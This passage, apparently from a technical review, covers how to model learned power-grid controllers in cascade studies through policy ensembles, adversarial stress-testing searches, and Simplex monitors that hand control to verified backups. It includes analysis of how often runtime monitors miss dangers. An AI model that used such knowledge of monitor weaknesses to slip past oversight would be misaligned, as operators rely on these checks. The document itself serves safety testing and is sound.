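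## Using several trained policies to represent doubt about one

A modeler who uses a misbehavior probability also needs a distribution of wrong actions, and usually has to invent one without access to the trained network. The modeler can instead train several networks for the same task (a policy ensemble) and record their actions in unfamiliar states. If the networks take different actions at 160% loading, training did not determine the action there, and the modeler can include those different actions in the system model.

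### Chance in the world and ignorance about the controller

Machine-learning researchers call variability in the world, such as which line a storm brings down, aleatoric uncertainty. Ignorance, such as not knowing how much load a vendor's controller sheds at 160%, is epistemic uncertainty.

The modeler has epistemic uncertainty about the controller when the deployed weights are unavailable or the final version hasn't been trained yet, as in a study of a grid planned for 2035. An ensemble of trained policies then represents the controllers that training might produce.

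If the modeler has the deployed network's weights and embeds the network in the simulation, there is no uncertainty about what it will do in a given state. Other networks trained for the same task may act differently, but they don't control the grid. The differences among all these networks show how much the results of training vary. They may also be a sign that the deployed network's action is arbitrary, but the simulation should still use that action because the real device will.

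The network's inputs may still be uncertain. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* uses an ensemble of possible load values to help correct noisy measurements, while the trained policy stays fixed. That ensemble represents doubt about the grid, and it would be just as useful if the controller's every action were known.

### How to make the members

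The simplest way to produce several policies is to repeat the training with different random seeds. The seed sets the network's initial weights and the order of its training examples. In reinforcement learning, it also affects which actions the policy tries, and so which states it visits. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026) used five seeds for each of two controllers, and a training run took about 15 hours on average. All ten agents ended with consistently positive rewards, but similar rewards in training don't show that they would act alike after an unfamiliar outage.

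Resampling changes the training data instead. Each member trains on a set the same size as the original, drawn from it at random with replacement, so some records appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. For a grid controller, the modeler could resample the demand patterns and outages used in training.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared how much uncertainty comes from the random seed and from the training data in four image and text classification tasks. They trained one ensemble on the full data and others on randomly reweighted versions of it. Changing the data contributed between 0.21 and 0.55 times as much uncertainty as changing the seed. An ensemble that varies only the seed therefore misses the data's contribution, which is smaller but substantial. The ratio may differ for controllers that generate their own training data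 by trial and error.

Resampling can't add states that the original data lack. If no record has a line above 120%, no resampled set has one either, and the members may all extrapolate in the same way. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this by making each member's output the sum of a trainable network and a random network with fixed weights.

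Suppose the right action at 100% loading is to shed 20% of the load, and the fixed random networks of two members output 5% and −10%. Training brings the trainable parts to 15% and 30%, so both members' totals are 20%. At 160% loading, there is no training data to make the trainable parts compensate, so the members can differ. *Scalable Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Operator Networks using Randomized Priors* (2022) cites theoretical results that this method gives conservative uncertainty estimates. But the amount of disagreement depends on how large the modeler makes the random networks, so it isn't a measured probability.

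A modeler who lacks the vendor's network probably doesn't know its design, reward or training simulator either. These choices can matter a great deal. In the experiment by de Jong and colleagues, for example, a graph network imitated the expert far better than a plain network did on grids with unseen outages.

| What the modeler changes | What the differences between members show | What the members still share |
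| --- | --- | --- |
| Random seed | Luck in training | Data or scenarios, simulator, reward |
| Data, by resampling | Dependence on particular examples | Gaps in the original data, simulator, reward |
| Fixed random network | Possible extrapolations beyond the data | Simulator, reward |
| Design, reward and simulator | Effects of the vendor's unknown choices | Anything that every version leaves out |

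### How sampling changes the cascade estimate

Suppose ten members respond to the same overloaded line. Eight shed 10 MW and two shed 200 MW. If the line gets less than 40 MW of relief, it trips and causes the loss of another 300 MW.

Averaging the actions gives (8 × 10 + 2 × 200)/10 = 48 MW, which no member sheds. This saves the line, so the total loss is 48 MW. If the simulation instead draws one member for each run, 80% of runs lose 310 MW and 20% lose 200 MW, for an expected loss of 288 MW. Averaging underestimates the loss by a factor of six because the average action leads to a smaller loss than any member's action.

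Some methods keep the spread of the members' actions as well as the average. *Efficient and Uncertainty-Aware Diffusion Framework for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) merges the members into a normal distribution and draws actions from it. In the example, this distribution has a mean of 48 MW and a standard deviation of 76 MW. About 26% of its draws are negative, which would mean adding load, and only about 2% reach 200 MW. A normal distribution is a poor summary when the members fall into two separate groups.

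The modeler also has to decide how long to keep a member. Suppose five lines overload in turn, and each time the same eight members shed 10 MW and the same two shed 200 MW. Ignoring line trips, the results are as follows.

| Sampling method | Average load shed | Chance of at least one 200 MW action | Chance of five 200 MW actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average the actions | 240 MW | 0 | 0 |
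| Draw one member per run | 240 MW | 20% | 20% |
| Draw a new member at each step | 240 MW | 67% | 0.03% |

Redrawing the policy at each step simulates a controller that switches between small and drastic responses to the same situation. This makes a single large action too common and a 1,000 MW loss far too rare. Redrawing is right only if the real device also picks at random at each step. The average is the same in all three rows only because no action affects a later one. When one failure can lead to another, the average changes too, as it did in the earlier example with misbehavior probabilities.

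Drawing one member per run works for a study of a single cascade. Over a year with ten cascades, the same controller is in service throughout, and the 20% is the modeler's degree of belief that this controller is the drastic kind. Drawing a new member for each cascade would raise the chance of at least one 200 MW action during the year from 20% to 89%. The clearest approach is to run a full set of cascades with each member and report ten estimates, one per member. Devices that run copies of one network should use the same member.

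Ten members give only a rough idea of the probabilities. If two of the ten shed 200 MW, the share of all possible training runs that would produce such a policy could be between about 3% and 56%, at 95% confidence. If 5% of training runs produce a dangerous policy, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten members is dangerous. These figures assume that the vendor trains its controller as the modeler does.

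### Whether disagreement rises in unfamiliar states

Most of the recent measurements come from robots. Researchers often report the AUROC, which here is the probability that the policies disagree more in a randomly chosen unfamiliar state than in a randomly chosen familiar one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of policies to control a simulated robot arm using camera images and written instructions. They then altered the starting observation in 17 ways. The AUROC of disagreement within pairs averaged 0.80 but varied widely.

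| Change to the starting observation | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Wrist camera blacked out | 1.00 |
| Instruction translated into German | 0.99 |
| Light reduced to 40% | 0.77 |
| Reported arm position wrong by 3 cm | 0.62 |
| Mild noise in both camera images | 0.59 |

Failing to detect the image noise did little harm because the noise caused no observed loss of success. The weak response to a false position reading is more worrying for simulating cascades, because faulty sensors may send plausible but wrong values during them.

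Disagreement was a weaker guide to failure. Within a single task, it separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.55 for ordinary starting positions, and 0.75 when some of the starts had altered observations. Across tasks, more disagreement was associated with less success (rank correlation 0.75), but the number of training demonstrations for each task correlated more strongly with success (0.82). In this test, disagreement seems mainly to have measured how well the training data covered a task.

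Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, introduced the disagreement score that Keller and colleagues used. They report that its accuracy in detecting failures was 8 percentage points higher than that of existing methods. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) perturbs a single policy instead of training more. The method's average AUROC for detecting failures was 0.866 over 12 groups of altered tasks, but only 0.640 in a group where objects had moved. Perturbing a network requires access to its internals, so a modeler can't use this method if the vendor withholds them.

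*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested an ensemble of networks that predict the next state, rather than an ensemble of policies. The tests added sensor noise, missing readings, sudden shifts in the observations and stuck actuators to six simulated control tasks. Disagreement among the networks detected these disturbances with an average AUROC of 0.864. A single network's prediction error did better, at 0.911, because it compares the prediction with what actually happened.

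They also found that many warning scores drift during normal runs. Eight of the 15 detectors they tested flagged an anomaly late in runs that had none, so they compared each disturbed run with an undisturbed one at the same time step. A modeler who sees disagreement rise during a cascade should make the same comparison, since some of the rise might have occurred without any outage.

These results suggest that disagreement usually rises in unfamiliar states, but not reliably enough to be used as a probability of misbehavior. A cascade estimate depends on whether the members' range of actions includes the deployed controller's action, but AUROC measures only how well a score ranks states.

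### Members that agree and are wrong

Low disagreement among the policies in an ensemble can mean that they all learned the right action or that they all learned the same mistake. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is inaccurate. Averaging removes the members' errors only to the extent that those errors are independent, and *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) calls full independence unrealistic.

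An alarm based on disagreement can also fail to go off. In *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026), an ensemble trained on expert demonstrations scores another policy's behavior and penalizes it when disagreement exceeds a threshold. With one type of policy, disagreement often stayed below the threshold, so nearly everything the policy did earned a positive reward.

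Policies trained in the same simulator can learn the same mistakes. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports that, in a calibrated simulation, operating costs were 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour with a learned controller and 8.8 with a rule-based one. In the real plant, they were 8.6 cents with the learned controller and 8.3 with the rules. The real test lasted only three days and involved a single learned controller. But if a simulator error caused part of the difference between the simulated and real results, ten policies trained there could all have learned to exploit it, and their agreement would not have revealed the error.

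The same could happen with grid controllers trained in Grid2Op. It leaves out voltage collapse, so no choice of seed would teach a policy to prevent one. In a more detailed system model, all ten members might let the voltage collapse in the same way. If the system model also leaves out voltage collapse, the cascade estimate is too low with every member.

A shared reward can have a similar effect. If it penalizes overloads heavily and lost load only slightly, all the members may shed too much load. No study of control policies seems to have measured how much of an ensemble's agreement comes from a shared simulator or reward.

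The evidence of shared mistakes is better for language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. *Hidden Clones* (2026) found that the errors of 17 models that interpret images were so correlated that the models were statistically equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. These models answer questions rather than control equipment, so the figures don't apply to grids. But they show that even a large and varied ensemble may be equivalent to only a few independent models.

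### Ensembles in infrastructure studies

No published power-grid study seems to run each member of a policy ensemble through a system model and report the resulting range of cascade estimates. It is less clear whether anyone has done this for water networks or road traffic.

For electricity, *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026) comes closest to this approach, but it uses a single policy with several critics. Each critic predicts the distribution of future rewards for the policy's action. The average variance of these distributions measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the differences between the critics' predictions measure epistemic uncertainty. Training rewards these differences to keep the critics from becoming too similar. High epistemic uncertainty triggers a backup controller.

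Zhang's test systems include a low-voltage network with 907 buses, and the unfamiliar scenarios include demand surges, sudden losses of solar power and falsified measurements. These scenarios disturb a single distribution network and don't involve cascading line failures. Since there is only one policy, the critics also can't be used to predict what a different controller would do. Their disagreement may not even reflect unfamiliarity, because variance among critics alone doesn't separate random noise from a true change in conditions, as *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) notes.

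*RE-SAC* (2026) reports results for bus-fleet controllers trained with different seeds. With two new seeds, a standard algorithm earned a reward of −482,000 ± 28,000, and a version trained with ten critics earned −446,000 ± 2,000. A less stable variant earned −863,000 ± 130,000. The variation of about 15% in the last case suggests that the training seed alone can noticeably change performance. However, two seeds are too few to estimate a distribution, and the results describe bus operations rather than the spread of failures.

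## Searching for controller behavior that sets off cascades

Misbehavior probabilities and policy ensembles affect a cascade estimate only if the simulated runs reach the states where the controller misbehaves. Runs that start from randomly drawn outages may never reach those states. A modeler can instead use an optimization program that chooses the outages, demand and sensor errors, runs the system model, and uses the outcome to choose worse conditions.

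### Why random sampling misses combinations

Take a grid with 186 lines and transformers, the number in the standard 118-bus test grid.

| Components lost | Combinations | Time to simulate all, at one second each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 186 | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 17,205 | 5 hours |
| 3 | 1,055,240 | 12 days |
| 4 | 48,277,230 | 1.5 years |
| 5 | 1,757,291,172 | 56 years |

These counts assume one level of demand and simultaneous outages. If each of three outages can happen at any of the 12 five-minute steps in an hour, the number of cases rises from about one million to 1.8 billion. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) assesses a learned grid agent by N-k contingency screening. With timing included, there are too many cases to screen completely even at k = 3.

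Suppose ten of the 1,055,240 triple outages lead the controller to start a large cascade. A modeler who draws triples at random needs about 316,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If the modeler instead draws outages at historical frequencies and only one run in 1,000 loses three components, the search needs about 316 million runs.

### Falsification

Falsification is a search for a disturbance that makes a system violate a stated requirement. The modeler writes the requirement in signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how quantities change over time. A program can then compute a margin for each simulated run, which is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it didn't.

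Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a simulated car whose speed must not exceed 120 in the first 20 seconds:

G₍₀,₂₀₎(speed ≤ 120).

G means "at every moment in this period", and the margin is the smallest value of 120 − speed in that period. When the driver released the throttle partway through, the speed peaked just below the limit of 120, so the margin was +0.42. With full throttle throughout, the speed exceeded the limit and the margin was −0.21, so this run is a counterexample.

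A second operator, F, means "at some moment in this period", and takes the largest margin instead of the smallest. For a load-shedding controller, the modeler might require that every overload ends within ten minutes:

G₍₀,₁₀₎F₍₀,₁₀₎(ρ ≤ 1),

where ρ is a line's loading and times are in minutes. Suppose the loading at five-minute intervals is 0.90, 1.30, 1.15, 0.96 and 0.92. The best value of 1 − ρ in the ten minutes from minute 0 is 0.10. From minute 5 it is 0.04, and from minute 10 it is 0.08. The margin is the smallest of these, 0.04. With slightly higher demand, the loadings might be 0.91, 1.32, 1.18, 1.02 and 0.97. The margin is then −0.02, and the line is overloaded for three steps in a row, long enough for Grid2Op to trip it.

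Falsification solves the problem

minimize m(φ, M(x₀, u)) over x₀ and u,

where φ is the requirement, M is the system model with the controller inside it, x₀ is the starting state, u is the disturbance over time, and m is the margin. The margin tells the search that the first of these two runs was close to a violation, which a simple pass or fail would hide. But the margin can jump when a line trips or the controller switches to another action, so falsification tools generally use optimizers that don't need a slope. The choice of which line to disconnect is especially awkward, because replacing line 12 with line 13 may change everything. Demand levels and the timing of outages are easier to adjust gradually.

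Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model to choose each new input based on the signal names and the results of earlier runs. The method needed fewer simulations on average than existing tools for 14 of 21 benchmark requirements, and for six of them its first input was usually enough. None of these benchmarks is a power grid. A language model can also infer from the names "throttle" and "speed" how to break a speed limit, but it may not be able to infer from the names of a grid controller's inputs which situations were missing from the controller's training.

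### Adaptive stress testing

The disturbance with the lowest margin may be too improbable to matter, since any grid fails if enough lines trip at once. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, search for the likeliest failure instead. At each time step t, the search chooses a disturbance xₜ, which has probability p(xₜ | sₜ) when the system is in state sₜ. The objective is to

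maximize p(x₀ | s₀) × p(x₁ | s₁) × … × p(x_T₋₁ | s_T₋₁), subject to s_T ∈ E,

where T is the final step and E is the set of failure states.

Lee and colleagues turn this into a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner controls the disturbances. Its reward is

- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step before the end,
- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in failure, and
- −d if the run ends without one, where d measures how far it was from failing.

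Adding the logarithms of the probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, as the objective requires. The logarithm of a small probability is a large negative number, so an improbable step greatly lowers the sum.

The bonus for causing a failure, R_E, has to be large enough that a failure scores higher than a run without one. Suppose a failure needs disturbances with a combined probability of one in a million, which gives a log reward of −13.8. A run without a failure has a probability of 0.01 and ends at a distance of d = 5 from failure, for a total of −4.6 − 5 = −9.6. Without a bonus, the run without a failure scores higher, so training steers the learner toward it. With R_E = 100, the failure scores 86.2, and the learner searches for the most likely way to cause one.

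The two objectives can select different failures. In this invented example, the requirement is to lose no more than 500 MW.

| Disturbance | Probability per run | Loss | Margin | Contribution to expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two lines trip at peak demand | 0.001 | 600 MW | −100 MW | 0.6 MW |
| A line trips while a sensor is broken | 0.0008 | 1,500 MW | −1,000 MW | 1.2 MW |
| Five lines trip | 0.000001 | 4,000 MW | −3,500 MW | 0.004 MW |

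A search for the lowest margin would return the loss of five lines, and adaptive stress testing would return the loss of two lines at peak demand. Neither would return the broken sensor, which contributes most to the expected loss. A modeler should therefore keep every distinct failure that a search finds, not only the one it returns.

### What stress testing found in an aircraft system

Lee and colleagues developed the method while helping to validate ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft come too close. Its designers computed its rules by optimization rather than by training a neural network, but the prototypes were compiled programs that hid their internal state, as a vendor's grid controller might.

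The search therefore worked without access to the state. At each step it chose a seed for the simulator's random number generator, which determined how the simulated pilots flew, and it could return to an earlier point by replaying the same seeds. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) notes that the simulator's models of sensors, aircraft and pilots were too complicated to control explicitly. The simulator only had to output the probability of each step, whether a failure had occurred, and the miss distance. The same method could search a co-simulation, provided every component takes its random numbers from seeds the search controls.

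A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined as two aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found a failure in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the starting positions made close approaches likely and the search chose the pilots' maneuvers.

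Several failures came from timing. In one, a pilot took five seconds to respond to an instruction to climb. By then the two aircraft had crossed in altitude, so the climb sent the lower one back toward the other. A grid controller that acts on old measurements could make a similar mistake. Other failures came from coordination. The systems exchange messages in pairs, so with three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two. The systems then told all three to follow the same climb rate, and they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, which tests with two aircraft could not have revealed. Learned controllers in neighboring districts could also work well in pairs but fail in larger groups.

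Lee and colleagues also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but TCAS, the system it was meant to replace, did not. They ran both systems with the same seeds and rewarded the search when only ACAS X failed. They found 28 such encounters from 2,700 starting positions. The reverse search, for failures of TCAS alone, found 39. On a grid, the same method could compare a learned controller with one that takes no action, to find blackouts that the learned controller causes rather than those that would happen anyway. The adversarial tests of competition agents did not clearly separate the two.

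According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), the version of ACAS X for large aircraft went through flight tests and a nine-month operational evaluation across the United States, in addition to simulation. Grid operators can't deliberately cause a large cascade to check a controller, so errors in a grid simulation are harder to catch.

### Searches on grids and in co-simulation

Pan and colleagues trained an adversary against learned grid agents. It chose which lines to disconnect, and when, based on how much this would harm the agent, so its training did not favor likely outages.

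Other grid searches look for fault chains, which are sequences of component outages. Dwivedi and Tajer (2025), in *Real-Time Risky Fault-Chain Search Using Time-Varying Graph RNNs*, trained a graph network with a memory of earlier stages to pick the components that fail at each stage. They sought a set of chains with the largest total load loss, regardless of probability.

On a 39-bus grid, the best version of Dwivedi and Tajer's search tried 1,200 chains, which lost an average of 92 MW each. The 1,200 worst chains on that grid lose an average of 730 MW, so the search found only 13% of the possible total loss. The best earlier method they tested found 7%. These totals include every chain the search tried, so they don't show how close it came to the single worst one. But a modeler who treated its output as a list of the worst chains would badly underestimate their losses. They did not test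 a learned grid controller. To adapt their method, a modeler would run the controller after each outage, so that its actions affect what fails next.

*Contingency Identification of Cascading Failures in Power Transmission Networks* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a search over a single number, the change in admittance of a line the user selects. Admittance measures how easily the line carries current. The search looks for the change that leaves the least power flowing through the grid at the end of the cascade. It uses slopes to find this change, but relays make the result jump, and a slope computed where no further relay trips does not reveal a trip just beyond that point. The simulation includes relays, high-voltage direct-current links and devices that adjust lines automatically. Its controllers are conventional, so the paper shows how to include control devices in such a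 search but does not cover learned controllers.

*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the co-simulations used for infrastructure. It used the FMI standard to connect compiled models of a ship's engine, rudder, autopilot and collision avoider. A learned search steered two other ships by choosing up to five intermediate waypoints for each. The search received only part of the simulation's state, so its network had a memory of earlier observations.

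The search caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the collision avoider followed simple hand-written rules and could respond to only one ship at a time, a weakness Sitorus and colleagues already knew about. They also scored the search on the cases used to train it and reported no comparison with random waypoints. The memory made little difference, with the search averaging 66.8 collisions with it and 65.2 without it over five training runs. Each run took about five days on 64 processor cores.

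They then changed the avoider so that it turned left instead of right, and the same search caused only 19 collisions. After they trained the search further against both versions, it caused 55. Most of the apparent improvement in safety therefore came from using a search trained on the old avoider. A utility that retrains its grid controller and tests it only on previously found failures could be misled in the same way.

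The reward in this study favored smooth turns by assuming that changes of direction follow a bell curve. This makes the ships' paths more plausible, but doesn't measure how often real ships take them. The search therefore finds plausible collisions, which aren't necessarily the most likely ones. On a grid, outage records could supply better probabilities for single line failures, though much less is known about combinations of failures.

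### Using found failures in a cascade estimate

The simplest way to use a failure found by the search is to replay it as a scenario. The modeler stores the starting state and the disturbances, then runs them in the full system model to see how far the cascade spreads. The full model has to simulate the part of the cascade that a Grid2Op run leaves out.

Counting these scenarios as ordinary random runs would distort the estimated average loss. Suppose 10,000 random runs lose an average of 100 MW, and the modeler adds 50 found failures that lose 2,000 MW each. The average rises to 109 MW. If the found failures have a combined probability of 0.0001, they should add about 0.2 MW.

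The failures a search finds can also serve as training data, as they did for Pan and colleagues. But training the controller further produces a different controller, so a modeler who wants to represent the one already in service should instead add the states the search found to a surrogate's training data.

A search can also look directly for differences between the network and its surrogate. It runs the same disturbances with both and rewards cases where the grid fails only with the network. A second search looks for cases where the grid fails only with the surrogate. Each case found shows where the surrogate needs more data.

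The modeler can then estimate the probability of failure with importance sampling, as blackout models do for relays, by concentrating new runs around the failures already found. The estimate will be too low if these runs miss another kind of failure. Drawing 10% of the runs from the original distribution gives every failure a chance to appear and keeps the ratio of true to simulated probability at or below 10 in every run.

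Even without new runs, separate failures with known probabilities give lower bounds on the total probability of failure and the expected loss. The three failures in the earlier table have a combined probability of about 0.0018 and contribute 1.8 MW to the expected loss, so the true totals are at least this large if the model is correct. The figures that Lee and colleagues report for individual encounters can't be added this way because they are probability densities for continuous quantities, such as turn rates. They can only help to rank failures.

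The largest loss found by a search is a lower bound on the worst case, while an envelope analysis gives an upper bound. If the search finds a loss of 450 MW and the envelope analysis gives a bound of 500 MW for the same set of disturbances, a tighter analysis can lower the upper bound by at most 50 MW. If the search finds only 100 MW, either the envelope is loose or the search has missed a larger loss.

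### What a search can miss or invent

When a search finds no failure, there may be none, or the search may have missed it. Lee and colleagues couldn't tell which was true of the 82 two-aircraft encounters in which the search found no near collision. Random tests can put an upper bound on the failure rate if enough independent cascades run without a failure. A search gives no such bound, because each disturbance it tries depends on earlier results.

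A search can also find failures that exist only in the simulator. If the system model counts a failed power-flow calculation as a blackout, the search gets the same reward for causing a solver error as for collapsing the grid, and causing the error may be easier. Random runs encounter such errors only occasionally, but a search will return to them once it has found one. The modeler should rerun each failure found with another solver, and preferably in a more detailed simulator. Conversely, no search can find failures that depend on physics the simulator omits, such as voltage collapse.

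Which failure appears most likely also depends on the assumed probabilities. In some of the near collisions that Lee and colleagues found, a pilot suddenly maneuvered toward another aircraft. They judged these cases even rarer than their model implied, because the simulation left out the early alerts that make pilots aware of nearby traffic.

For grids, the assumption that outages are independent may matter most. Suppose each of two lines trips in about one hour in 10,000. If the trips are independent, the probability that both lines trip in the same hour is 10⁻⁸. But suppose half of each line's trips come from storms, which occur in one hour in 1,000 and trip each line with a probability of 5%. The probability that both trip in the same hour is then about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or 250 times higher.

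If the controller also fails when one line trips while a sensor is broken, a combination with a probability of 10⁻⁷, the search returns that failure when the model treats line outages as independent, and the loss of both lines when it includes storms. A modeler who weights the two-line failure by its probability under independent outages would also make its contribution to the cascade estimate 250 times too small.

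## Modeling the switch from a learned controller to a verified backup

A search that finds no failure doesn't prove that a controller is safe, so a utility may install a second controller to take over when the learned one seems about to do harm. One practical reason for such protection, given in *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025), is that grid operators may be unable to check every manufacturer's new controller.

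Switching to a verified backup can also help the modeler. While the backup is in control, its rule determines the action, so the modeler doesn't need to know what the neural network would have done. But the system model has to include both the device that decides when to switch and the backup's performance in the states where it takes over.

### Switching controllers or replacing actions

The Simplex architecture combines a learned controller, a verified backup, and a monitor. The learned controller proposes an action at each step. The monitor checks whether the backup could still recover the system after that action and, if not, hands control to the backup. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. The backup can be much simpler than the learned controller because the two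 don't have to perform the same functions, as *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains. For example, a backup for load shedding might only disconnect fixed blocks of customers in a fixed order.

A shield replaces individual unsafe actions but leaves the learned controller in charge. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes it from a safety filter, which changes an unsafe action only as much as necessary. If the learned controller proposes unsafe actions at five consecutive steps, the shield replaces each one separately. Each replacement may be acceptable by itself, but together they may not form a plan for ending an overload. Simulating a shield requires a substitute action at each step, and simulating a Simplex switch also requires a record of which controller is in charge.

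The best-known success of this approach comes from aviation. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 and the aircraft went into a dive. An automatic system took over and leveled it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the incident. The system overrode a person, but the paper notes that the same method works with any primary controller, because the monitor doesn't rely on how that controller makes decisions.

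### States from which the backup can recover

A system can still be within its limits when it is already certain to break them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't stop in time. A state is recoverable if the backup can take over there and keep the system safe from then on.

For the overloaded line in the earlier examples, suppose the backup can shed 10% of the remaining load every five minutes, and the line trips if it is still overloaded after 15 minutes. If current falls in proportion to load, each cut multiplies the line's loading by 0.9.

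| Backup takes over | Actions before the line trips | Highest loading it can correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediately | 3 | 137% |
| After 5 minutes | 2 | 123% |
| After 10 minutes | 1 | 111% |

At 160%, the line is still in service, but this backup can't keep it in service even if the monitor reacts immediately. Whether recovery is possible therefore depends on the backup's strength and the time left, as well as the state of the grid.

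In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested a Simplex switch on a simulated microgrid with solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery. A neural network controlled the voltage of the solar inverter. The backup was a droop controller, a conventional device that adjusts voltage and frequency in proportion to changes in power.

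They first computed a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state. Wherever h is positive, the droop controller can keep the voltage within its limits. At each step, the monitor predicts the value of h one step ahead if the network's action goes through, and subtracts e, the largest possible error in the prediction. It switches if

predicted h − e ≤ 0,

or if the state is so close to the edge of its permitted range that e may no longer be valid. Suppose h falls by 0.03 per step and e is 0.01. At h = 0.10, the result is 0.06 and the network stays in control. At h = 0.04, the result is zero and the backup takes over.

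Damare and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the system safe forever if it starts in a recoverable state. A cascade can break that condition, because losing a line can instantly move the grid out of the recoverable region, before the monitor has an action to check. The proof, like a reachable set, holds only for the equations used to derive it, and a line trip changes those equations. For a similar reason, Damare and colleagues left out runs in which the battery switched between charging and discharging.

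The switch was tested with a dummy controller that steadily raised the voltage. The backup took control about three steps, or 9 milliseconds, before the voltage would have passed its limit, so the monitor was not overly cautious. The trained network never triggered the switch in 100 ordinary runs on each of three microgrid layouts. It also kept the voltage steady when the diesel generator was disconnected, and when the battery was disconnected as well. These are good results for the network, but they provide little evidence of how the backup would perform after a large outage.

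Computing recoverable states for a large grid runs into the limits of reachability analysis described earlier. The modeler can instead save the simulated state at several points in a cascade, let the backup take over from each, and record whether the cascade stops. At one run per saved state, 1,000 cascades with 20 saved states each require 20,000 extra runs.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) applied the saved-state method to simulated robot arms. Of 66 failed runs of one policy under altered conditions, only 34 contained a saved state from which either continuing the policy or switching to a scripted recovery had, by a cautious estimate, at least an even chance of success. In some other conditions, the recovery script made success less likely than leaving the policy alone. A backup for a power grid could also make some states worse, and the saved-state method would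 show this.

Some backup controllers have not been proven safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace such a proof. The system model then has to run the same checks.

### What a perfect switch leaves out

A realistic model of a fallback needs to include the possibility that the monitor reacts too late or the backup fails.

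| Part of the switch | What the model needs | Usual effect of leaving it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed dangers | How often the monitor fails to react in time, for each kind of state | Cascade estimate too low |
| False alarms | How often the backup replaces a controller that would have coped, and the resulting loss | Too low if the backup sheds load |
| Delay | Time from measurement to the backup's first action | Too low |
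| Recoverable states | Loadings and outages from which the backup succeeds | Too low |
| Switching back | When the learned controller regains control | Too low or too high |

Suppose that in dangerous states the monitor reacts in time 90% of the time, and the backup cannot recover from 30% of the states in which it takes over. If every missed danger ends in failure, the probability of failure is

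0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37.

The backup's failures account for 0.27 of the 0.37 total, almost three-quarters. A perfect monitor would lower the total only to 0.30, but halving the backup's failures would lower it to about 0.24. If the learned controller recovered by itself from half of the dangers the monitor missed, the total would be 0.32.

A model that assumes a perfect switch leaves out the runs most likely to become large cascades, because in those runs both the learned controller and its backup have failed. In an earlier example, the expected size of a cascade was 2.5 failures when control worked throughout and 10 when it did not. With a 37% chance that control fails, drawn once for each cascade, the expected size is 5.3, but a model with a perfect switch would still give 2.5.

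Both percentages are likely to get worse as a cascade progresses, so the modeler needs separate values for its late stages.

### How good monitors are

A monitor can compare the current state with the training data, use the disagreement among several policies, or predict the result of each action. Whichever signal it uses, a miss rate measured on one set of faults may not apply to another. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) gives a bound on the miss rate of the form

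δ + 1/(N + 1) + D,

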